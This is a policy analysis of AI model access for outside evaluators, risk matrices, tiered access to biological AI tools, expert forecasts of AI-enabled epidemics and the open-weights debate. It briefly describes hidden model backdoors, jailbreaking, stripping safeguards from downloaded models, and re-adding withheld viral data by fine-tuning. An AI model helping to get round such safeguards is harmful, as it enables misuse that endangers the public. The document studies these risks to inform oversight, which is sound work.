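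Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. With full access to the internals, researchers have found harmful behaviour that did not show up in question-and-answer testing. Deeper access and more time can also prevent false alarms, since testers can rerun a test that gave a surprising result and check what caused it.

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, which they match to the standards in the EU's code of practice.

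| | Level 1 ("best practice") | Level 2 ("state of the art") | Level 3 ("more innovative") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to a version without safety training and with filters off | Adds fine-tuning and word probabilities | Adds full internals and custom training methods |
| Information | Outline of training data, system prompt, safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and settings | Adds full internal test reports and details of the datasets |
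| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the test results |

More of one part of access doesn't fully make up for less of another. For instance, a complete description of the training data won't necessarily reveal a hidden backdoor (a trigger that makes the model misbehave) that inspecting the model's internals might find. And testers who have only a week can't make much use of thousands of pages of documents.

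Charnock and colleagues based these levels on a survey of companies' and evaluators' published reports, existing standards and research papers, not on ratings by a panel. They sorted the results partly through discussions with experts, whose individual views they do not report. They acknowledge that evaluators may get access that has not been made public. Some boundaries between levels are also unclear. They describe level 1 testers as having too little time to design their own tests and level 2 testers as having longer, but the minimum is 20 business days for both.

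Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 access now without much added security risk. That seems reasonable, since companies have already provided most of its elements separately. The case for level 3 is less certain because outside evaluators have not yet tried full access on a closed model, and the evidence that it finds more problems comes from open models.

### What "high" means in RUSI's matrix

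The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security risks of giving evaluators access to AI models. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff of AI companies. Three online workshops took place between October and December 2025, with support from Google. Participants commented on drafts of the study's matrix between workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper early in 2026. The study covers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by government regulators.

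The matrix has eight rows for types of access, although the summary mentions six types and the chapter on the matrix mentions seven. The rows range from sending queries to handling the computers that run the model. The columns are seven security risks, such as theft of the model or of a tester's password, plus "weaponisation", meaning use of the model to cause real harm.

Each rating shows how much a type of access contributes to a threat. Access is rated "high" if it is a primary means of amplifying the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it. It is rated "medium" if it helps meaningfully but is not the main means, and "low" if its contribution is indirect or limited. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on research, public incidents and the experts' views, and call them "indicative rather than conclusive".

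A high rating doesn't mean that an attack is likely or would do great damage. For example, permission to change a model's internals gets a high rating for manipulation of the model almost by definition, because it is permission to alter the model. The rating would be the same for a careless start-up and a heavily guarded laboratory.

The older matrix appears to conflict with RUSI's because their ratings mean different things. Brammer's group rated query APIs low-medium for malicious use, although it knew users would try to get round the safeguards. In RUSI's matrix, query access has a high rating for getting round safeguards. Both ratings can be right, because typing questions is the main way to attack a chatbot's safeguards, whether or not such attacks usually lead to serious harm.

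Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, and that queries and evaluation data carry the least overall. Counting 3 points for each high rating, 2 for each medium and 1 for each low gives a rough check of this. The table shows the total for each type of access and the average across its rated cells.

| Type of access | High | Medium | Low | Total | Average |
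|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the internals | 4 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 2.57 |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Reading the internals | 2 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 2.33 |
| Queries | 1 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 1.86 |
| Training data | 2 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 2.17 |
| Evaluation data and results | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 1.83 |
| Configuration | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1.80 |
| Connected tools and environment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.50 |

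Permission to change the model's internals ranks highest on both measures, so that finding is robust. The bottom of the ranking is less certain. Configuration, which includes the model's standing instructions, scores slightly below queries and evaluation data on both measures. Connected tools have the lowest total but the second-highest average, because six of their eight cells are marked "N/A". One of those six is credential theft, even though an earlier table in the paper links connected tools to that risk. Adding up ratings is a crude way to summarise "overall" risk, but so is any other, and the paper doesn't explain which method it used.

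Hurel and colleagues, like Brammer, give a single rating per cell, without individual answers. But they cite research or incidents for many cells, so readers can see where the evidence is strong. A company could use the matrix as a checklist when an evaluator asks for access, which is one of the uses its makers intended.

A company deciding how much access to grant would also need to weigh the security risk against the benefit of better tests. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability, which evaluators would miss 30 per cent of the time with shallow access and 10 per cent of the time with deep access. Deep access then cuts the chance of an undetected danger from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. It would still be worth granting if it added a 1 per cent chance of an equally harmful leak. But if the chance of a dangerous ability is only 2 per cent, deep access cuts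 the chance of an undetected danger from 0.6 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a reduction smaller than the added risk of a leak. Neither RUSI's workshops nor Charnock and colleagues produced estimates of these quantities.

### Scoring biological tools

Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, for instance to predict a protein's shape or design a new protein. Developers can build many of them with modest computing power and public data, so there may be no large company to control access. Experts have therefore tried to sort the tools by risk and match each group to a level of access.

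RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a global risk index of AI-enabled biological tools in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the team defined eight categories, found 1,131 tools and narrowed them down to 57 of the most advanced. The team then assessed each tool's potential for misuse, its maturity and its availability, and combined these into one score.

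RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 shortlisted tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria reports that the remaining 29 require no immediate action. More than 60 per cent of the red tools were open source. The red tools make up 23 per cent of the shortlist, but the team picked the shortlist for advanced capabilities, so this figure can't be applied to biological AI tools in general.

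Counting availability makes sense for finding the tools that need attention first, since an attacker can't use a tool that nobody has released. But using the same score to decide on access would be a mistake. An unreleased tool could score lower because it is unavailable, and the low score could then be a reason to release it. For that decision, assessors need to rate what the tool could do if people had it.

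Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the 57 tools it assessed. The secrecy is understandable, because a list of the most dangerous tools would also help someone looking for them. But it prevents outsiders from scoring the same tools and comparing results.

RAND is now developing a successor that will update continuously. A language model will do some of the first screening and pass tools on to experts for review. Governments that RAND trusts will get detailed assessments, and the public will get summaries. Developers will also get a calculator that turns a tool's features into a provisional risk rating. Two people who enter the same features should get the same rating, which would be an improvement on group discussion. But they could still disagree about which features the tool has, and the formula could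 produce the same error each time.

### From a risk level to an access tier

NTI has proposed rules for using a biological AI tool's risk to decide who may use it. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), the project team first interviewed developers and funders in six case studies of managed access. It then interviewed 15 more people about a first version of the framework and discussed a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025. The report lists the participants but attributes their opinions to "one", "several" or "many" interviewees and doesn't include individual answers. Carter and Butchello alone are responsible for the text.

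They define four risk levels. At each level, the checks depend on whether users download the full model or use it through an API.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable people with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3: medium | As at level 2, but with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable people with a legitimate affiliation |
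| 4: high | As at level 2, but with a specific project that requires the tool | As at level 2, but with a reason to use the tool |

One of the report's examples is a model that redesigns a virus commonly used to deliver gene therapy, so that a patient's existing immunity does not block the treatment. Carter and Butchello put this model at level 3. Evading immunity could be harmful outside medicine, but the model is unlikely to work for other viruses, which is presumably why it isn't at level 4.

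Suppose a university laboratory has built such a model and a doctoral student at a hospital abroad wants to use it. For API access, the laboratory would check the student's email address or phone number and confirm the link with the hospital. To let the student download the model, it would also hold a video call or check an identity document, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. If a suitable course on preventing misuse existed, the laboratory would ask whether the student had completed it. The licence would forbid the student to pass the model on.

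A small disagreement about the risk level would change these arrangements considerably. If the laboratory had chosen level 2, anyone could use the API without any check. At level 4, the student would need to show documents for a specific project, such as a grant, before downloading the model. An error of one level matters more here than in Brammer's matrix, where it only changes a colour, because it affects whether the developer knows who its users are.

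Developers choose the level by judgement, as the framework has no formula for it. They compare their tool with a list of possible misuses, adapted from the risk index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They then consider whether it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything known, or works across many organisms. Two careful people could weigh these factors differently. Carter and Butchello place a general model trained on genetic or protein data from many forms of life at level 2 because no experiment has confirmed its results, but someone more worried about its breadth might choose level 3.

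Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment by people who understand biological weapons and the groups that might want them. Few developers can consult such people, so many would grade their own tools, perhaps with little outside advice. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic who serves on promotion committees, universities reward researchers for publishing code and weights, while running a restricted service costs money and earns little credit. If so, academic developers who are unsure between two levels have a reason to choose the lower one.

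CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to use such tiers for an AI platform it is building. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes stricter checks for users of riskier data and tools. The plan shows that an organisation finds the idea practical enough to try. It is weak evidence that other experts would independently agree, because Carter also led the NTI report and the same philanthropy, Sentinel Bio, supports both projects.

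### Tiers for data, and tools used together

Restricting a tool does little if others can easily rebuild it. Carter and Butchello note that someone with a tool's code, training data and enough computing power can produce an equivalent one. In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues therefore proposed sorting biological data into five levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. According to the blog post, they modelled the scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories already use, with each level adding controls to those of the level below.

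The main evidence for the proposal comes from models trained with some data left out. ESM3, a protein model, did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2, a genome model, showed a similar decline when trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This evidence is more direct than any behind the access matrices, because it compares models trained with and without the data. Withholding data can therefore limit what a model does, but experts still have to judge which datasets belong at which level.

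Bloomfield and colleagues would keep most biological data open and restrict only a narrow set of new data on viruses, mainly data linking a virus's genes to properties such as how easily it spreads. They accept that this could conflict with the need to share data quickly during an outbreak, when the restricted data may be most useful to vaccine developers.

Both schemes grade one tool or dataset at a time, although people increasingly use tools together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum based partly on conversations with experts, warns that general AI systems could let people with less expertise use advanced biological tools. Two systems that look acceptable separately may therefore be riskier together. A tool that only a few hundred specialists could operate when its developer graded it might deserve a higher level once an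 AI agent can operate it for anyone.

API access can reduce some of the risk, because a developer can notice unusual patterns of use and change the checks. Some of NTI's interviewees thought even basic checks could help keep automated systems out.

### Could another panel fill in the same cells?

Most of the ratings in these studies summarize discussions and are not estimates in the strict sense. A strict estimate would give a quantity that someone could later compare with events, such as the chance that criminals use a particular model in a successful attack within a year. "Medium-high" gives no quantity, so no event could show that it was wrong. The ratings also cannot be used to calculate how much extra harm a release would cause, because the step from "medium" to "medium-high" might mean a tenth more harm or ten times as much.

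The summaries may still be sound, and the simplest check would be to see whether a second group produced the same ones. Agreement among the existing studies can't settle this, because they cover different people, risks and models. The studies are also not fully independent, which is hard to avoid in a small field. RUSI's paper uses the same three evaluator levels as Charnock and colleagues. Trager took part in RUSI's workshops, and Markus Anderljung, an AI governance researcher, contributed to both matrices.

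A proper repeat would also have to account for agreement by chance. RUSI's matrix contains 47 ratings: 13 high, 26 medium and 8 low. Two panels that assigned ratings at random in these proportions would still agree on about 19 cells (41 per cent). A second panel that matched the first on 33 cells (70 per cent) would therefore score only 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

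Another panel would probably reach the same broad findings. It would very likely agree that developers have less control over downloaded models than over hosted ones, and that permission to alter a model is riskier for its owner than permission to query it, because both follow from how the technology works. It is much harder to predict whether a second panel would also rate a race to the bottom "medium" for a modular API, because that depends on how companies compete.

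Organisers could make the ratings easier to check by describing one imaginary model in detail, so that everyone rates the same thing, and by collecting private ratings before and after a discussion, as in the IDEA protocol. They would then publish the full distribution of ratings and ask a second panel to rate the same cells without seeing it. At a minute per cell, RUSI's full matrix of 64 cells would take each expert about an hour. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a partial precedent, in which RAND and NTI sent questionnaires to about 25 experts before a 2025 workshop in Paris.

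## What do experts expect access restrictions to achieve?

To estimate how much safer people would be if developers withheld a model's weights, organisers have to ask experts for at least two probabilities, one with the restriction and one without. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Their experts thought a package of safeguards would cancel most of the extra danger from more capable AI. But closed weights were only one part of the package, so the result is weaker evidence about restricting access than about the package as a whole.

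### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They were well placed to judge whether an amateur could grow a virus. The questions about safeguards also required them to judge how well an AI company can stop users from getting round its filters, and it is less clear that they could do this.

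Each participant estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which AI had shown a particular ability. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

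These conditional forecasts are not quite estimates of cause and effect. If AI matched the virologists early, it would probably be advancing quickly in other ways too, and an expert might raise the estimate for that reason. Forecasts about safeguards have the same problem. A government that requires closed weights may also watch closely for outbreaks, and an expert who assumed so would give a lower forecast. Or the government may have acted because a near miss revealed more would-be attackers than expected, which would raise the forecast.

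### From 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent

For the questions about safeguards, participants assumed that AI had enabled 10 per cent of non-experts to make live influenza virus in one scenario and 50 per cent in the other. In the 50 per cent scenario, the median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent.

The experts then assumed that two kinds of safeguard were in place. The first required frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights, and protected against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Under the second, major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards, the experts' median estimate of the risk fell to 0.4 per cent. The safeguards also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline in the 10 per cent scenario.

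In these estimates, AI raised the annual risk from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent, and the safeguards lowered it to 0.4 per cent. The safeguards therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89 per cent. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that reduction would prevent 850 expected deaths a year.

The 89 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. The table shows three hypothetical experts whose median answers match the real panel's.

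| | Baseline | With capable AI | With AI and safeguards | Share of rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 74% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Expert C | 2% | 5% | 3% | 67% |
| Calculated from medians | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 89% |

None of the three experts thinks the safeguards would remove more than 74 per cent of the rise. Analysts can avoid this problem by calculating each expert's percentage first and then taking the median, which is 67 per cent here. The result is also sensitive to small changes. If the real panel's last median had been 0.5 per cent instead of 0.4, the share removed would have been 79 per cent.

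Medians also don't show how far apart the experts are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey by the same institute, in which 77 forecasters considered a slightly broader outcome: an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter gave at least 200 times that, 1 per cent or more. Two people that far apart could agree that safeguards remove nine-tenths of the added risk and still disagree about whether that reduction justifies a new law.

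The later survey lends some support to the size of the rise. Its forecasters considered a laboratory trial in which novices with AI attempted three tasks involved in making a virus. Their median forecast of an outbreak if half of the novices succeeded was 1.3 per cent, close to the earlier panel's 1.25 per cent. The tasks did not extend to making influenza, so the two questions are not identical.

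### Why the risk rises only about fourfold

Enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza would multiply the risk by only about four. One explanation is that most people have no wish to start an epidemic, and those who do face other obstacles. Righetti (2025), a researcher at the think tank GovAI who also worked on the larger study, tries to quantify these obstacles in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His model covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people that lead to an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

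Righetti estimates how many people have various levels of training, what share could make a virus, how many would try and avoid being stopped, and how likely a released virus is to spread widely. In his main scenario, AI helps many more science graduates to make influenza and helps with planning. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. Most of the newly capable people are in groups he thinks are less likely to try. He also gives a released virus only about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, with or without AI.

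Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, a little below Righetti's figures. Some of their ranges for the same factor did not overlap, even though each range was meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards his. He accepted this risk to give them more detail to work with.

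All these estimates describe the risk before safeguards, so they help in judging the most that restrictions on AI could achieve. Limiting who may use a model can reduce the number of people who gain a dangerous ability from it, but does little about those who already have that ability. In the larger study, therefore, even perfect restrictions on AI models would have removed about 0.95 percentage points of risk, leaving the original 0.3%.

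### Closed weights, filters and DNA screening

The fall to 0.4 per cent is the combined effect of closed weights, protection against jailbreaking and DNA screening, so it isn't an estimate of what closed weights would achieve alone. Short descriptions of the result make this easy to miss. The institute's list of key findings mentions only anti-jailbreaking measures and screening, while the fuller explanation lower down adds that frontier models would have to be proprietary. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions only "LLM safeguards" and mandatory screening. The figure could be cited both by campaigners for closed weights and by people who think filters and DNA screening make closed weights unnecessary.

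The two measures could contribute in very different proportions and still produce the same total. Suppose the restrictions on AI models alone would remove 85 per cent of the rise, screening alone would remove 30 per cent, and the two work independently. Together they would leave 0.15 × 0.70, or about 10.5 per cent of the rise, which matches the panel's medians. The total would be the same if screening removed 85 per cent and the model restrictions removed 30 per cent.

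For a government that already has good DNA screening, adding the model restrictions would lower the yearly risk by about 0.57 percentage points under the first of these two possibilities. Under the second, the reduction would be about 0.04 points, because screening has already dealt with most of the problem. The panel's combined figure doesn't show which one to expect.

Screening also works against attackers who don't use AI. If it halved the original risk from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent, a total of 0.4 per cent would include 0.25 percentage points of risk added by AI, and the package would have removed 74 per cent of the added risk instead of 89 per cent. The simple subtraction attributes the whole improvement to blocking AI-assisted attacks, although part of it may come from stopping people who would have tried without AI.

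Combining closed weights with protection against jailbreaking made sense, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and closing the weights achieves little if a hosted model answers every question. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports, for example, that the developers of the first Evo model, a biological tool, left harmful viral data out of its training, but users put such data back by fine-tuning the model. There may therefore be no single answer to how much of the benefit comes from each measure.

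DNA screening is easier to consider separately. CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as separate points where governments could act. For a decision about releasing model weights, the most useful comparison would keep screening and the filters on hosted models the same and change only whether people could also download an equally capable model. Organisers could ask for both estimates with weak screening and again with strong screening. These four questions would be a modest addition to a study with 13 capability scenarios.

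Real policy also falls short of what the panel assumed. A Belfer Center report describes safeguards on frontier models in the United States as mostly voluntary, and notes that DNA screening rules do not bind the whole private market. The 0.4 per cent forecast therefore assumes several new laws, and a government that can pass only one of them would need a different estimate. A government deciding whether vetted scientists may use a model without its filters would also need a different estimate, because the headline result does not separate those scientists from the public.

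### Agreeing that a measure helps

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 of the 303 experts invited. They rated how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. The survey did not ask how much each measure would reduce risk. It covered the large models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

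Of the 27 measures, the closest to keeping weights closed was staged deployment, in which a developer starts with a few API users and adds more as monitoring builds confidence in the model's safety. The definition also required developers to go through such a stage before releasing a model's weights. An expert who liked gradual API access but opposed any precondition for open release could give only one rating, so this item has a bundling problem too.

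Another measure would have companies check customers before giving them access to models with very high potential for misuse or letting them generate large amounts of output. Neither these checks nor staged deployment was among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues singled out for strong agreement and frequent selection.

Outside audits before release did make that list. Between 62 and 87 per cent of respondents agreed that audits would be effective, depending on the risk, and almost two-thirds put them among their ten choices. The auditors would be able to fine-tune the model through an API or have other suitable technical access. Two measures that would give vetted researchers access to models ranked higher when respondents rated each measure separately than when they chose ten. Respondents could agree with any number of measures, but choosing ten made them decide which mattered most.

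These percentages depend on who answered. Only six respondents worked in industry, which would have to carry out most of the measures. This low response may have raised the level of agreement, if people in companies are less worried about AI or more aware of the practical difficulties. Just 12 respondents specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although the results for those risks include ratings from experts in every field.

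Uuk and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices, a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. That survey covered artificial general intelligence in broad terms and did not collect experts' reasons. Uuk's team wanted to study specific risks, and gathered about 120 pages of written comments. Uuk's team also cites work by Schuett and colleagues as a source for its items on staged deployment, customer checks and outside audits. Agreement between the two groups of experts on these measures would therefore be weaker evidence than if the two teams had chosen the measures independently.

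Experts can agree widely that a measure would reduce a risk while expecting the reduction to be small. Suppose nine of ten experts think that outside audits would reduce a risk by 5 per cent, and the tenth thinks they would do nothing. Six of the same ten think that closed weights would reduce it by 60 per cent, and the other four expect no effect. More experts expect audits to help, but the average expected reduction is 4.5 per cent for audits and 36 per cent for closed weights. A government that chose audits because more experts agreed on them would be choosing the measure with the much smaller expected benefit.

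Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This let respondents judge each measure without considering whether a particular agency could carry it out. But the assumption probably favours measures that are hard to do well. For example, customer checks look better if nobody can borrow a colleague's account, and audits look better if the auditors are always independent and have enough time.

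Experts can also agree on advice that is too general to guide a decision. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), some of whose members were on the epidemic panel, published *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* in 2025. The paper notes that biosecurity experts commonly recommend managed access for these tools, but adds that without well-defined threats, developers can't tell which tools need it or who should run it.

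Numerical forecasts avoid some of these problems because experts have to say how large an effect they expect. These forecasts are also easier to misread as precise. Williams and colleagues named the safeguards, unlike the MIT survey's "pragmatic mitigations" scenario. The next improvement would be to ask about each safeguard separately.

### The costs of restriction

The epidemic panel's headline forecasts cover only one outcome, so the 0.4 per cent would stay the same even if closed weights delayed a cancer treatment by a year. The Belfer Center's report lists faster drug discovery, better mRNA design and individualised cell therapies among the civilian benefits of combining AI with biology. If the weights were closed, researchers could still get some of these benefits from hosted models. The main losers would be people who need to run or modify a model themselves, and those whose legitimate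 questions the filters block.

The forecast may account for some effects on defence. If restrictions slowed work on a vaccine, an outbreak that might have killed 50,000 people could kill more than 100,000, and a careful forecaster would allow for that. But a forecaster could also have thought only about attackers, and the median doesn't show which effects were considered. Asking separately about attack and defence would show whether experts had considered both.

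Uuk and colleagues let respondents mark a measure as "not feasible" if the technical knowledge to carry it out did not exist. At least 91 per cent of respondents considered each measure feasible, but that doesn't show that the measures would be cheap or that smaller developers could afford them. Experts could mention drawbacks in their comments, and some did, but the ratings measured only benefits. The choice of ten measures did not account for costs either, since a whistleblower protection policy and a full outside audit each counted as one choice.

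Righetti's estimates allow a rough comparison with costs. In his main scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, a harm he values at roughly $100 billion using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or $52 billion on the same basis, though subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate. If AI reaches the level he describes, these sums are the upper limit on the yearly benefit of restrictions against that one kind of attack.

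Organisers would need an estimate of how much useful research and defensive work a particular restriction would prevent to complete the comparison. Experts would have to consider a ban on downloadable weights separately from a check on API customers, because the two would affect this work very differently. Laboratory scientists like those on the epidemic panel would be well placed to estimate the losses in their own fields.

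## Where do experts agree and disagree about open weights?

Most experts in these surveys and forecasts answered privately, and the organisers counted or averaged their answers. Governments also learn what experts think about open weights from documents that people negotiate or sign in public. By mid-2026 the two best-known opponents in this debate rejected a general ban on open-weight models and accepted that nobody can recall published weights. They still disagreed about whether open models help defenders more than attackers and what developers should have to show before publishing.

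### What a signature means

A Delphi study can report that 17 of 20 experts agree, but public statements rarely have a numerical threshold for consensus. Their organisers adjust the wording, or look for supporters, until enough people will sign. The table compares four such statements.

| | Who chooses the participants | How it records dissent | What a name on it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited meeting (Carnegie, 2024) | The host | As open questions, without names | The person shares the view but doesn't commit their employer |
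| Government declaration (Paris, 2025) | Governments | Only through missing signatures | A government gives political support |
| Open letter (July 2026) | Signatories choose to join | Not at all | An organisation endorses a finished text |
| Scientific assessment (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | A chair leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | In general terms, without names | The person contributed but may disagree with parts |

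The declaration came from the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to Özcan and colleagues, its 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the most advanced models separately, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Open letters select most strongly for agreement, and a letter with 270 signatures doesn't show how many organisations read it and declined to sign.

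### Carnegie's meeting of both camps

In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, invited experts from AI companies, universities and campaign groups to Bellagio, Italy. After several days of structured discussion they wrote a joint paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which Carnegie published in July. It lists seven points of "emerging consensus" and 17 open questions. The 18 authors included four Carnegie staff, as well as staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, and of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed.

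Two of the seven points are about terms. Openness is a spectrum, and an open model is not the same as open-source software, partly because many model licences restrict use. The group also agreed that publishing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do. It said tentatively that it had seen no compelling evidence of a major company releasing an open model when it clearly shouldn't have.

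The other three points concern release decisions. Both open and closed models have a legitimate place, but a small group of mostly future models may need "precautionary friction", such as a staged release. Developers should weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits. Because the evidence is incomplete, a release decision depends on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate, which is a value judgement they should explain publicly.

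The group left several questions open, including whether risk thresholds should be numbers or descriptions, how to divide responsibility between companies and governments, how to choose the baseline for marginal risk, and how much releasing a model's weights matters compared with other design choices. Members also disagreed about testing, with some hoping better tests would show how close a model was to a danger zone and others expecting people to keep arguing about where the zone begins.

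Because its signatories hold different views, this paper is better evidence of agreement than one signed by a longer list of like-minded people. Meta's global AI policy director accepted that some models may need restricted release, and an Anthropic researcher accepted that open models are a lasting and positive part of the field. But both signed as individuals, and the paper states that signing commits neither them nor their employers to anything. It also doesn't show which sentences the group had to soften to get everyone to sign.

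### How the International AI Safety Report words agreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* went through a more formal process. More than 30 writers, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full control of the text. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, as did companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The report's list of countries includes China but not the United States. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio, the chair.

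Bengio and colleagues state without hedging that published weights cannot be recalled, that users can remove safeguards from open models more easily, and that more researchers can study them. They are more cautious where the answer depends on values, saying that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits "may outweigh" the added risk, depending on the decision-maker's risk tolerance. They list how well safeguards for open models work in practice as a gap in the evidence. Elsewhere, they report strong convergence on core findings but say contributors differ on how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate.

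The *International AI Safety Report* changed its treatment of marginal risk between editions. The 2025 edition reported a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. The 2026 edition calls this "one approach", says it is complex in practice, and warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. The writers may have changed their minds or just drafted more cautiously. Anyone citing the 2025 consensus should know that the 2026 edition did not repeat it.

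The Carnegie paper and the safety report are not fully independent. Elizabeth Seger, a British policy researcher, signed the paper and helped write the report, and at least two other signatories of the paper informally reviewed the report.

Experts agree more easily on research priorities than on rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as "a shared international interest" and calls for tests of worst-case misuse. Supporters and critics of open release can both want that research, since each side may expect the results to support its position.

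### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the industry's response, an open letter dated 24 July. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

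Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They write that open models lower costs, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let many teams find and repair flaws. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared training resources and to avoid "premature restrictions", but do not say when a restriction would no longer be premature.

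### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the letter that they widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

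Amodei read the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejected both claims and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy. The signatories had been more cautious than his summary suggests, writing that safety "may depend" on letting more people test models. They used cybersecurity as their example of defence and did not mention biological weapons, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

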